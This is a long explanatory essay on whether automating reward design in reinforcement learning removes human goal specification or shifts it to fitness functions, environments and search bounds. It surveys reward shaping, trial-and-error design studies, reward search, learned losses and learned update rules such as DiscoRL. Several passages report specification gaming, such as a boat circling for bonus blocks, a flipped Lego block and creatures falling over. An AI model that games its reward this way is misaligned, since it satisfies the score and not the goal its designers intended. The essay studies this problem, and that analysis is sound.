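# Does automating reward design remove human specification or only move it up a level?

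## What a reward specification contains and how to count the human part

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Researchers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. Someone has to decide what earns the score, and people often get this wrong. So since the late 2000s, researchers have built software that does part of this work by searching for a scoring rule, writing one as code, or grading the behaviour directly. People disagree about whether this removes the human work of specifying a goal or only moves it to an earlier choice that fewer people look at. Debating this requires a list of what a specification contains.

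### An arm, a cube and a score

When a robot arm learns to lift a cube off a table, the arm and cube are in some state at each moment, described by the joint angles, the cube's position and whether the fingers are closed. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns a state into an action. The reward function assigns a number to what the arm does at each step. In training, the policy drives the arm through one attempt, called an episode, and the reward function scores every step. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high scores more likely. This loop may run millions of times. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the episode, usually discounting them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so that an earlier reward counts for more than the same reward later.

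The documentation of robosuite, a simulator of robot arms, lists two rewards for this task. The sparse version gives 2.25 when the cube is off the table and 0 otherwise. The shaped version is the sum of three components: up to 1 for bringing the gripper close to the cube, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for lifting it. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and hardly ever lifts the cube, so under the sparse version almost every attempt scores zero and gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. The shaped version avoids this by rewarding partial progress.

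In a hand-written reward of this kind, the lifting component defines the task, and the reaching and grasping components only make it learnable, since having the arm hover next to a cube is not a goal in itself. But the algorithm maximises the sum of all three.

In robosuite's default setting this does little harm. An episode lasts a fixed 1,000 steps, and an arm that holds the cube up collects 2.25 per step, against at most 1.25 for an arm that grips the cube and leaves it on the table. If someone changed the simulator so that an episode ended when the arm lifted the cube, an arm that lifted it on step 20 would collect at most 26 points (ignoring discounting), while an arm that gripped the cube and never lifted it could collect nearly 1,250. The best policy would then be to grip the cube without lifting it, even though the reward function had not changed.

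Misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward scores and what its author wanted, and reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score in a way the author did not want. By 2020, when they published *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned a bonus for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The Lego designers had defined the task badly, whereas the boat's designers had a clear goal, finishing the race, but undermined it with a bonus meant to help the agent learn. Krakovna and colleagues also count the training environment as part of the specification,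 and the fault in the cube example lies there.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

For learning aids there is a partial cure. Shaping is extra reward added to make a goal easier to learn, and in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of it that cannot change which policy is best. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for states that look promising. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the learner receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

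F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(F here is a shaping term. Everywhere below, F is the fitness function.) *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) restates the theorem that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the added term is also optimal without it. This is because every gain in potential is followed by an equal loss, so no loop through the states adds up to a net gain.

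Numbers make this easier to see. Let the arm pass through four states, with potential 1 when it is away from the cube, 4 when it touches the cube, 6 when it grips it, and 0 once the cube is up and the episode is over. Let γ be 0.9 and let the lift pay 10. On the direct route the shaping terms are 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, then 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, then 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6. Discounted to the start, they add up to 2.6 + 1.26 − 4.86 = −1, which is minus the potential of the starting state. Every other route from the same start gives the same −1. A flat bonus of 3 for each new touch of the cube behaves very differently:

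| What the arm does | Lift reward only | With potential-based shaping | With 3 points per touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches, grips, lifts | 8.10 | 7.10 | 11.10 |
| Touches, backs off, touches again, grips, lifts | 6.56 | 5.56 | 11.99 |
| Touches and backs off for ever | 0 | −1 | 15.79 |

Potential-based shaping lowers every total by 1 and keeps their order. The touch bonus reverses the order, so the arm that taps the cube forever gets the highest total. But with these numbers, lifting stays the best policy as long as the bonus is below 1.9. A designer who tries a bonus of 1 sees no problem and may conclude that touch bonuses are safe.

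The guarantee holds only if the last state of an episode has potential zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sums the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps and finds that everything cancels except γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), the discounted potential of the last state minus that of the first. The learner's actions can affect which state comes last, so a nonzero potential there can change which policy is best. Grześ gives a case with two end states, one worth 100 points with a potential of 10, the other worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, ending in the worthless state gives the higher shaped return. The zero-potential condition also applies to whatever state the arm is in when a time limit ends the episode.

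Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth. Wiewiora showed that adding the shaping term to it produces the same updates as leaving the term out and raising the initial estimates by Φ. Such a potential therefore has little to do with the goal. It is a first guess about where to look, and experience can overwrite it, though a bad guess can still slow learning.

In practice, designers often do not keep the two purposes apart by using a plain success reward for the goal and a potential to aid learning. The theorem protects the optimal policy, but Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that a learner with limited memory, data or computation may never reach that policy. Such a learner may behave better under a reward that changes the optimal policy than under one that preserves it. For this reason, Sorg, Singh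 and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the agent's goals from the designer's and look for the rewards that best serve the designer.

### What design by hand costs

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% of them had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The paper then measures the effects of this practice in a small grid world where an agent scores a point for every step on which it is not hungry, but cannot eat while thirsty. A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

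Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents under 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how many true points the agents earned. They then changed one setting of the learner, the discount factor γ, and ranked the functions again. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agents trained on one function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 points at the higher setting and between 87,000 and 102,000 at the lower. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 functions that people had written, five of the six pairs of algorithms gave rankings with little or no correlation. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the reward has become tuned to one learner. Anyone who changes the learner may have to redesign the reward.

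They also watched 30 people do the job for an hour each, choosing their own reward, algorithm and settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped did much better under some standard algorithm than the one they kept. Of all participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. That seems a sensible ranking of the states, but the rewards add up over 200 steps, so the agent, like the arm that holds the cube down, does best by exploiting the reward, in this case by standing at the water and drinking for ever at 0.3 a step. Most participants (83%) reasoned state by state in this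 way, and only 30% remarked on how the rewards would accumulate.

This is one toy world, and "expert" loosely describes a group that included seven advanced undergraduates. But the setup also made the task easier. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain success reward, so nobody needed shaping, yet 97% shaped anyway. Booth and colleagues also gave participants the true measure of success, which is itself hard to write down in many real tasks. They advise practitioners to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

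### The reward design problem

Automated reward design starts from that separation. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed that a reward is good to the extent that an agent trained on it does well by some other measure, which they called fitness. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the designer looks for

R* ∈ argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[F(A(R))].

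Read it from the inside out. R is a candidate reward function. A is the whole training procedure, which takes R and returns a policy. F is the fitness function, which scores that policy. E averages over the luck of training and testing. 𝓡 is the set of candidates under consideration, and R* is a candidate with the highest average. (Singh and colleagues let F score the agent's whole history, its early blunders included; later work mostly scores the finished policy.)

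In the cube example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the intended behaviour is to pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. F is the share of test attempts with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give F = 0.8. The reward R may contain any mixture of terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The designer no longer cares whether those terms are faithful to the goal, only whether the trained arm scores well on F. A machine can then propose a reward, train the arm, score it and revise the reward, since each step needs only F as a guide.

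People have not left the formula, though. They can still enter it in seven places.

- They choose F. "Off the table", "at the marker" and "at the marker for two seconds" are three different tasks, and an arm that flings the cube into the air may pass the easiest of them.
- They write the task description, if a language model proposes the rewards. The one in the cube example is "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker", which leaves out the two seconds.
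- They decide which variables the reward may use and what to call them. In Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a language model writes reward code after reading the simulator's own source code, where it finds names such as "fingertip_pos". A programmer chose that name, and it tells the model what the number means. If the simulator has no variable for the force of the grip, no reward can penalise crushing the cube.
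- They build the training environments: the table, the friction, the range of starting positions, the rule that ends an episode.
- They set the bounds of 𝓡. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each of the four numbers, which makes 6,561 combinations, and then struck out those that plainly encoded the wrong task. That left the 5,196.
- They appoint the judge, where no formula for F exists and a person or a model has to watch the arm and rate it. Somebody picks the model, writes its instructions and places the camera.
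- They decide when to stop. A budget of five rounds with ten candidates each, a million simulation steps per candidate, is a human decision, and so is the verdict that the winner is good enough to use.

Few of these tasks look like reward design to the people who do them. For example, a programmer who names a variable or ends an episode early is thinking about software.

### Three ways to count

Whether automation reduces the human part depends on what one counts. The specification burden is the set of human choices a system needs in order to pursue the right goal, and one can reasonably measure it in at least three ways.

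Effort is the time people spend writing and revising the reward, and watching and interpreting training runs. It is the easiest to observe, and it is what practitioners complain about.

Information here means what people must supply because the machine has no other way to get it. When the options form a fixed menu, it can be measured in bits. Picking one reward out of 5,196 takes log₂ 5,196, or about 12.3 bits. Most specifications come with no menu, which makes the information harder to count. "Lift the cube" is a short instruction, but it works on a language model only because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing what lifting normally involves. The information people supply has hardly shrunk if that writing counts as human input, but it has nearly vanished if only what this user typed for this task counts. Both ways of counting seem defensible, but a fair comparison has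 to use the same one throughout.

Dependence is how much the final behaviour changes if a given choice is wrong. If a designer sets the grasping bonus at 0.3 instead of 0.25, the error alters one term of one reward and probably has no visible effect. But if F counts a lift at one centimetre when the designer meant four, the error can reorder all fifty candidates in the search, and the winner may be an arm that nudges the cube up onto its edge.

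One answer is that automation reduces the total amount of human specification. The best argument for this is that F adds no new demand, because a person who designs a reward by hand already needs some idea of success to tell whether a revision helped. Automation keeps that requirement but removes the need to choose weights and bonuses and to fit the reward to a particular learner. Krakovna and colleagues note that recognising a good outcome is often easier than writing a rule for it, so the part that remains should be the part people do best. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study had a correct measure of success and still wrote bad rewards more often than not, so a machine that works directly from the measure has a fair chance of doing better.

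The rival answer is that automation concentrates the specification in fewer choices, so each one matters more. On this view, a person who tunes a reward by hand also adds information about the goal. Someone who watches an arm slam the cube into the table will change the reward, even if no written measure of success mentions slamming. A program that judges candidates only by F can't make those corrections. It also tries far more candidates than a person would and picks the one that scores highest on F, so it is more likely to find behaviour that scores higher on F than it should. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so correct specification matters more as the algorithms improve.

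The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because people can put in less effort while the result depends more on what they still specify. The answers differ on how much information people must supply. If automation shrinks the burden, a short fitness function F and a one-sentence description should be enough to get the intended behaviour on new tasks, without anyone watching the runs and repairing the measure. If automation concentrates the burden, the old failures should reappear in the fitness function, the description or the judge, and people should have to fix them there.

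## Searching for a better reward under a fixed measure of success

The simplest way to automate reward design is to keep the fitness function F fixed and have a machine try rewards until it finds one that trains an agent to score well on F. Singh and colleagues did this in 2009, in a grid world that Booth and colleagues later adapted to study how people design rewards by hand.

### Food, water and 3,240 rewards

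The world is a six-by-six grid, and walls with gaps divide it into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water. These corners vary between environments but stay fixed for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. On each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating ends its hunger for one step, while drinking ends its thirst until it returns, which happens with probability 0.1 on each later step. As in Booth and colleagues' version, fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and thirst prevents it from eating, so it can't just stay beside the food.

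Singh and colleagues listed 3,240 candidate rewards, each with its four numbers between −1 and 1, and tried them all. For each one, their program drew a set of environments, let a new Q-learning agent live out its life in each, and averaged the fitness. It repeated this for several learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best average, so a reward would not lose merely because the learner's settings suited it badly. The winner looked like this:

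| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Under this reward, a hungry agent receives 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty, although F does not include thirst. The penalty helps because Q-learning passes credit back one step at a time. If only eating is rewarded, the agent must walk from water to food and eat many times before it learns that drinking is useful. With the penalty, drinking increases the agent's reward immediately.

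Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included a thirst penalty, but the penalty had to be in a narrow range around 0.04. Some other rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the agents drank too much and seldom ate. The small negative rewards for hunger also help, probably because they make actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores more. The obvious reward, a positive number when fed and 0 otherwise, can't encourage exploration in this way, and it did very poorly.

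A person might well guess that thirst should be penalized, but would be unlikely to guess a penalty of 0.04. Picking one reward out of 3,240 takes about 11.7 bits of information, all of which came from the search. The search also guards against a mistake that Booth and colleagues saw people make, which was to write a reward under which the agent does best by drinking forever. Such an agent hardly ever eats, so its fitness is close to zero and the search discards the reward. The search therefore reduces both the effort and the information required from people, because nobody has to know which reward trains the agent best.

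### What the extra reward makes up for

A limited learner can do better at a goal when its reward differs from that goal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) identify short lifespans as one such limit, since their agents mostly didn't live long enough to learn the fittest policy when rewarded for fitness alone.

In a more extreme case, a simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two ends, and the bird can't see it without standing on the same square. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world that it learns as it goes. But the model doesn't record where the bird has just looked, so it predicts worms in places where the bird found them before. With a reward of 1 per worm, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps,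 while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5.

The search then mixed two terms, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty term is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The best mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. The model was as poor as before, but this reward kept the bird searching, and it ate 408.7 worms.

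Sorg and colleagues used the same corridors, made the worm visible, and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. At eight steps, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the plain reward produced the best possible behaviour. The novelty term therefore reflects the learner's weaknesses rather than the goal. A search finds those weaknesses by itself, but it has to run again whenever someone changes the learner.

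### From a list to a gradient

Trying every reward on a list works when four numbers define the reward, but not when the reward is a neural network with thousands. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which creates new small programs by varying the ones that score well. Given hunger and thirst as inputs, his search found a reward that beat the best one on the list, because it could use values between those listed. Adding the agent's position as an input produced a slightly better reward. When he added irrelevant random numbers instead, the search slowed down only a little. So people may not need to know which variables matter, at least when there are only a few.

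In 2018, Zheng and colleagues replaced evolutionary search with gradient updates. Their agent has a policy with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η. The game's score, which they call the extrinsic reward, serves as F. The reward network adds an intrinsic reward, whose only purpose is to help the policy learn. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent plays with its current policy and records what happens.
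2. It improves the policy on both rewards together: θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J^(ex+in). Here J^(ex+in) is the expected discounted total of the game score plus the intrinsic reward times a weight λ, and α is the step size.
3. The algorithm computes how the game score alone would respond to a small change in θ′, and how θ′ would have responded to a small change in η. The chain rule combines the two: ∇_η J^ex = ∇_θ′ J^ex · ∇_η θ′.
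4. It moves the reward network in that direction: η′ = η + β∇_η J^ex, where β is a second step size.

Suppose the network gives a small reward for steering left at a certain bend. A slightly larger reward would have made the new policy steer left there slightly more often. If steering left there is correlated with a higher game score, step 4 increases the reward. Step 3 strictly requires a new game played with the new policy, but to save data, the method reuses the old game and reweights each action by how much more likely the new policy is to take it than the old one.

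On each of 15 Atari games, agents with the learned reward outscored agents without it, by more than ten percent on nine. The comparison somewhat favored the learned reward, since Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 settings of two extra constants per game and plotted the best, while the plain agent kept its default settings. They also tested five simulated robots that received their score only every 20 steps, this time without tuning the constants for each task. The learned reward helped four of these and made the fifth, Ant, worse. An exhaustive search that includes the plain fitness reward can't select a reward that does worse than it on F, apart from measurement noise. The gradient method lacks that guarantee, and it optimizes only one policy update ahead.

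### Rewards for a whole lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, lengthened the view. Their outer objective is the lifetime return,

G^life = Σ γ^t r_(t+1), summed from t = 0 to T − 1,

where r is the task's own reward and T is the number of steps in a training life, which may span thousands of episodes. Every life starts with a random policy and a newly drawn task, and only the reward network carries over from one life to the next. The policy learns from the network's reward alone. The network has a memory, so what it pays can depend on everything the agent has done so far. Nobody can trace a gradient through a whole life of updates, so the method follows it through five and has a second network estimate the return from the rest of the life.

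The tasks were small grid worlds, each designed to test whether a reward could capture a particular kind of knowledge. In Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stays in one place for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, then to go straight back to it in later episodes. A standard novelty bonus kept the agent exploring even after it found the goal.

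In Random ABC, an episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects. For each life, the program draws A's value from between −1 and 1, B's from between −0.5 and 0, and C's from between 0 and 0.5. In one life with values of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the learned reward steered the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second and back to A in the third, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. In a variant where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap, which weakened the agent's habits before the values changed. In a harder variant, the objects were boxes that opened only with a key. Agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open one, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

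The reward also worked for learners that weren't used to develop it. In Random ABC, it could train agents whose controls were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. Booth and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reward tuned to one learner often fails with another. The network's memory may explain the difference, since it lets the reward respond to the new agent's progress, which a reward made of four fixed numbers can't do. But the evidence for this transfer comes from a single room measuring five squares by five.

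### What people still wrote

People had already made important choices before any of these searches began. Singh and colleagues gave the bird's reward a novelty term because they reasoned that the bird would have to keep exploring, so the search only had to find the weights. In another experiment, with food hidden in boxes, they tried various rewards in that world before picking the values to search over, so they were now using trial and error to set the bounds of the search instead of the reward. *Reward Function Design*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that for a future AI with general abilities, a clever method of choosing among rewards is no help if every reward in the space is bad. The spaces that Singh and colleagues searched always included a plain fitness reward, so at least one option was as good as F. The learned network of 2020 needed no hand-made novelty term.

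The method did need a distribution of tasks, and much of what it learned came from that distribution. The learned reward discouraged visits to B because the researchers had given B a range with no positive values. It steered the agent away from the better object ahead of the swap because they had scheduled a swap every 250 episodes. If the swap in a real task came at episode 300, the same reward would probably steer the agent away too early.

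The length of a life is another human choice, though it looks like a technical setting, and it can change which reward the search finds. In Random ABC, A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25. If we ignore discounting and assume the agent can walk straight to any object, an agent that lives for two episodes averages a total of 0.5 by taking C twice, but only 0.39 by trying A first and then choosing between A and C. Over the 50 episodes that Zheng and colleagues used, always taking C averages 12.5, while trying both and keeping the better one averages about 19. The same search would therefore produce a reward that encourages trying A when the life is 50 episodes long, and one that ignores A when it is two.

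In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) ran the same search in the video game Pong for three different goals, which were winning points, losing them, and keeping the ball in play. The eight candidate rewards gave 0 or 1 depending on where the ball was. For winning, the search selected a reward of 1 when the ball got past the opponent. For long rallies, the selected reward also gave 1 while the ball was between the paddles. For losing, the search selected a reward of zero everywhere, under which the agent learned nothing and so kept losing. The procedure worked equally readily for all three goals, and only the goal function, F, determined which behaviour it favoured.

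The search would optimize a mistaken F just as readily. Suppose a designer wants the hungry-thirsty agent to meet both its needs. F should count the steps on which it is not hungry *and* not thirsty, but the designer types "or". An agent that stands at the water and drinks whenever thirst returns is not thirsty on about ten steps in eleven, so over 75,000 steps it scores roughly 68,000 without eating. An agent that goes back and forth between food and water scores less, because it is both hungry and thirsty for much of the walk back. Rewards that produce heavy drinkers were already among the 3,240, where the correct F ranked them low. The mistaken F would rank them at the top, and a more thorough search would only find rewards that keep the agent from being thirsty on more steps.

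The designer may notice the starving agent and add a rule that points count only if the agent has eaten within the last 500 steps. A reward network with a memory could meet that rule by rewarding the agent for one quick meal every 500 steps and for drinking the rest of the time.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes this kind of repair as common among researchers who evolve programs and robots by mutation and selection. An intuitive fitness function produces an absurd result, the experimenter patches the function, and the patch may open another exploit that needs its own patch. When Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for moving forward, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that covered the distance by falling over. Lehman adds that researchers often leave such failures out of their papers because the repairs happen before the experiment they report. A published one-line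 fitness function may therefore have taken far more human work than its length suggests.

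## Learned loss functions and learned update rules

The searches described so far changed the reward and left the learning algorithm as people had written it. That algorithm usually adjusts the policy by means of a loss, a number that training pushes down. One of the simplest losses for an episode is

L = −R · Σ log π(a_t | s_t),

where R is the total reward for the episode and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. If R is positive, reducing L makes those actions more likely, and a larger R gives a stronger push. People worked out this formula and its many refinements by hand. A learned loss puts a neural network in its place, and an outer loop finds the network's parameters.

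### Evolving a loss

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with two loops. The inner loop trains a policy from scratch on a learned loss. The outer loop changes the loss so that policies trained on it earn more reward.

1. The outer loop holds the loss parameters φ. In each round it draws 64 vectors of random noise ε, scales them by a small number σ and adds each to φ, which gives 64 slightly different losses.
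2. It gives each loss to four of its 256 workers. Each worker draws a random task from a family, such as a hopping robot with random gravity, friction and body mass, and starts a policy with random parameters θ.
3. The policy acts, and every 32 to 128 steps the worker updates it by gradient descent on the loss: θ ← θ − δ∇_θ L.
4. After a fixed number of steps, between about 8,000 and 65,000, the worker runs the finished policy three times and reports the average return, F.
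5. The outer loop moves φ towards the noise that went with high returns: φ ← φ + δ′ · (1/64σ) · Σ F(φ + σε) ε. (Here δ and δ′ are step sizes.)

To illustrate step 5 with one parameter and two noise values, suppose σ is 0.1 and the noise values +1 and −1 lead to returns of 300 and 200. The sum is 300 − 200 = 100, and dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 500. This is the slope of the return between the two trials, since the return rose by 100 while φ rose by 0.2. The slope is positive, so φ goes up. This technique, called evolution strategies, needs only the final returns, which suits the problem because nobody can write the return of a fully trained policy as an explicit function of φ.

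The loss network takes in the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, including states, actions and the policy's outputs. In four of the seven task families, it does not take in the reward. For the first 500 of 5,000 rounds, Houthooft and colleagues mixed in an ordinary hand-written loss and faded it out, so the search started close to something that already worked.

In those four families, agents trained on the learned loss improved faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm, even though PPO received the reward and the learned loss did not. The test favoured the learned loss, because the outer loop had fitted it to each family and PPO has trouble with such small batches of experience. But the learned loss also produced useful exploration in another family, where each robot earned points for hopping either forwards or backwards and could not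 observe which direction was rewarded. There the loss received the reward, and it led agents to try one direction and then, if necessary, the other, while PPO agents often got stuck.

The agents in the four families can do without a reward only because the outer loop has already used it. The return in step 4 came from rewards that people wrote: forward velocity for the hopping and walking robots, and minus the distance to the target for the reaching arms. Evolution built those goals into the loss. If a designer decides that forward velocity was the wrong measure, they have to correct the outer objective and evolve the loss again, because the finished loss has no reward term to edit. For one of the reaching arms, evolving the loss took each worker about 196 million steps.

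### Hints that people give only once

*Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) trains the loss function with gradients instead of evolution, using the same chain rule that Zheng and colleagues used to train a reward network. A hand-written task loss scores the updated policy, and its gradient flows back through the update to the learned loss's parameters φ. Bechtle and colleagues found that adjusting φ after every inner step worked best, so the outer loop evaluates the learned loss by its next update, whereas evolution evaluates it by the finished policy. On two simulated robots, policies trained on the learned loss needed on average about a fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80% of task performance.

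The task loss can also contain information that will be unavailable after the loss has been trained. In a standard test problem, a car must climb a steep hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first move away from the goal to gain speed. An algorithm that only reduces the distance to the goal tends to fail. Bechtle and colleagues supplied intermediate goal positions while training the loss and withheld them afterwards. New policies trained on that loss reached the goal after a few updates. A loss trained without the intermediate positions failed, as did a conventional trajectory optimiser.

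This supports the view that automation reduces how much people have to specify, at least when many tasks share one loss. People supply the hint once, and every later policy benefits from it. But they have to know roughly how to solve the problem before they can decide where to put the intermediate goals.

### Learning what to predict

Most hand-designed algorithms use a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given state, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) left the value function out and let the outer loop find a replacement. Its system, Learned Policy Gradient, trains a network that serves as the whole update rule.

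The agent has two outputs. One is its policy, and the other is a vector y of 30 numbers that has no assigned meaning. At each step, the update network (usually called a meta-network) takes in the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It works backwards through the agent's recent experience and produces two things: a number π̂, which sets how far to raise or lower the probability of the action, and a target ŷ for the prediction vector. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

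Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) − α_y ∇_θ D_KL(y_θ(s) ‖ ŷ)].

The first term changes the behaviour. The second pulls the prediction towards its target, where D_KL measures the gap between them and α_y sets the strength of the pull. The predictions are meaningless at first and do not help. They become useful only if the meta-network finds both a target worth predicting and a way to use the prediction when it sets π̂.

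The meta-network is trained with meta-gradients, which measure the rate at which an agent's later return changes as the update rule's parameters η change. As in Zheng and colleagues' work on lifetime rewards, the program backpropagates through only a few updates at a time. It then averages the meta-gradients over many agents in different environments.

The training environments were 15 toy problems. Some were small grids with objects worth 1 or −1 point, and others were chains of choices in which the first action decided a reward that arrived only at the end. After training, Oh and colleagues found that they could recover ordinary value estimates from y almost as accurately as a standard method produced them. They could also recover values for shorter time horizons, which a single value estimate does not contain, so the outer loop had found something like a value function that held more information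 than the standard one.

The learned rule beat A2C, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, on most of the toy problems. On Atari games, far more complex than anything in its training, it produced agents that outscored humans on 14 games, though A2C still did better overall. Results on Atari improved as Oh and colleagues added toy environments to the training, and the chains with delayed rewards helped a great deal.

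People still added four penalty terms to keep the outer loop stable and chose the learning settings for each new use by hand. If the approach succeeds, Oh and colleagues expect researchers to spend less time writing algorithms and more time building suitable sets of environments. That would move human effort up a level, since building an environment includes deciding what it rewards.

### From toy grids to 103 games

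DiscoRL is a much larger version of the same idea. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had a meta-network define the loss by outputting targets for each agent's policy and predictions. The agent's updates move both towards those targets. As before, meta-gradients from a large population of agents train the network. They trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside its training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set.

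DiscoRL reportedly beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and improved when it was trained on more games and more varied ones. Some of its predictions spiked before large rewards or changes in how random the policy was. Training took a lot of computation. Disco57 was trained for about 600 million steps on each Atari game, or roughly 34 billion in total, and Disco103 was trained for 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores.

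*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested the released Disco103 on a much smaller scale. New agents with small networks trained for four million steps on each of six games. In the four Atari games, they received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The table gives the average score of five agents per method. DQN is a hand-designed algorithm, and the "untrained rule" is a DiscoRL-style meta-network with random parameters.

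| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of six games. This is weak evidence against the original results, because DiscoRL's training used image-based agents that learned for 20 to 200 million steps. But it suggests that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in its training.

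### Where the goal comes in

The GREMLIN column comes from an experiment that separates learning how to learn from learning which goals to pursue. Gaspard followed DiscoRL's procedure but trained the rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. Half the reward in each game depended on agreement with a random strategy, and the other half on a random score for the state that followed, so the rewards reflected no human goal. The resulting rule still beat the untrained one on all six human-designed games, though it did worse than DQN on each. Some of what the rule learned did carry over, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there was only one training run and agents differed widely.

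An update rule can improve without human goals in its training because it takes the reward as an input. When someone uses the rule on Space Invaders, the goal is whatever the game's programmers chose to award points for. But Houthooft and colleagues evolved some losses that don't take the reward as an input, and each of these contains the goal of its family of tasks.

In the formula for reward design, argmax E[F(A(R))], Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL replace A, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, but they don't supply F. During training, the outer objective is the return in the training environments, and people wrote the rewards that make up that return, with the exception of GREMLIN. When the learned rule is later used in a new environment, that environment's reward determines what the agent pursues. This saves researchers the work of inventing an algorithm, which was never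 part of specifying what the agent should achieve. The change may even create new work, because Booth and colleagues found that a reward tuned to one learning algorithm often does badly under another.

Human choices also shaped the random games, even though their rewards were random. Gaspard rejected random strategies that chose one action more than 75% of the time, and kept only games in which a conventional algorithm could learn to beat simple repeated actions.

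### Better return, fewer finished tasks

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 in settings where several agents learn together, which was not part of its training. The paper compared it mainly with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. On the first set of standard multi-agent tasks, Disco103 received less reward than MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs.

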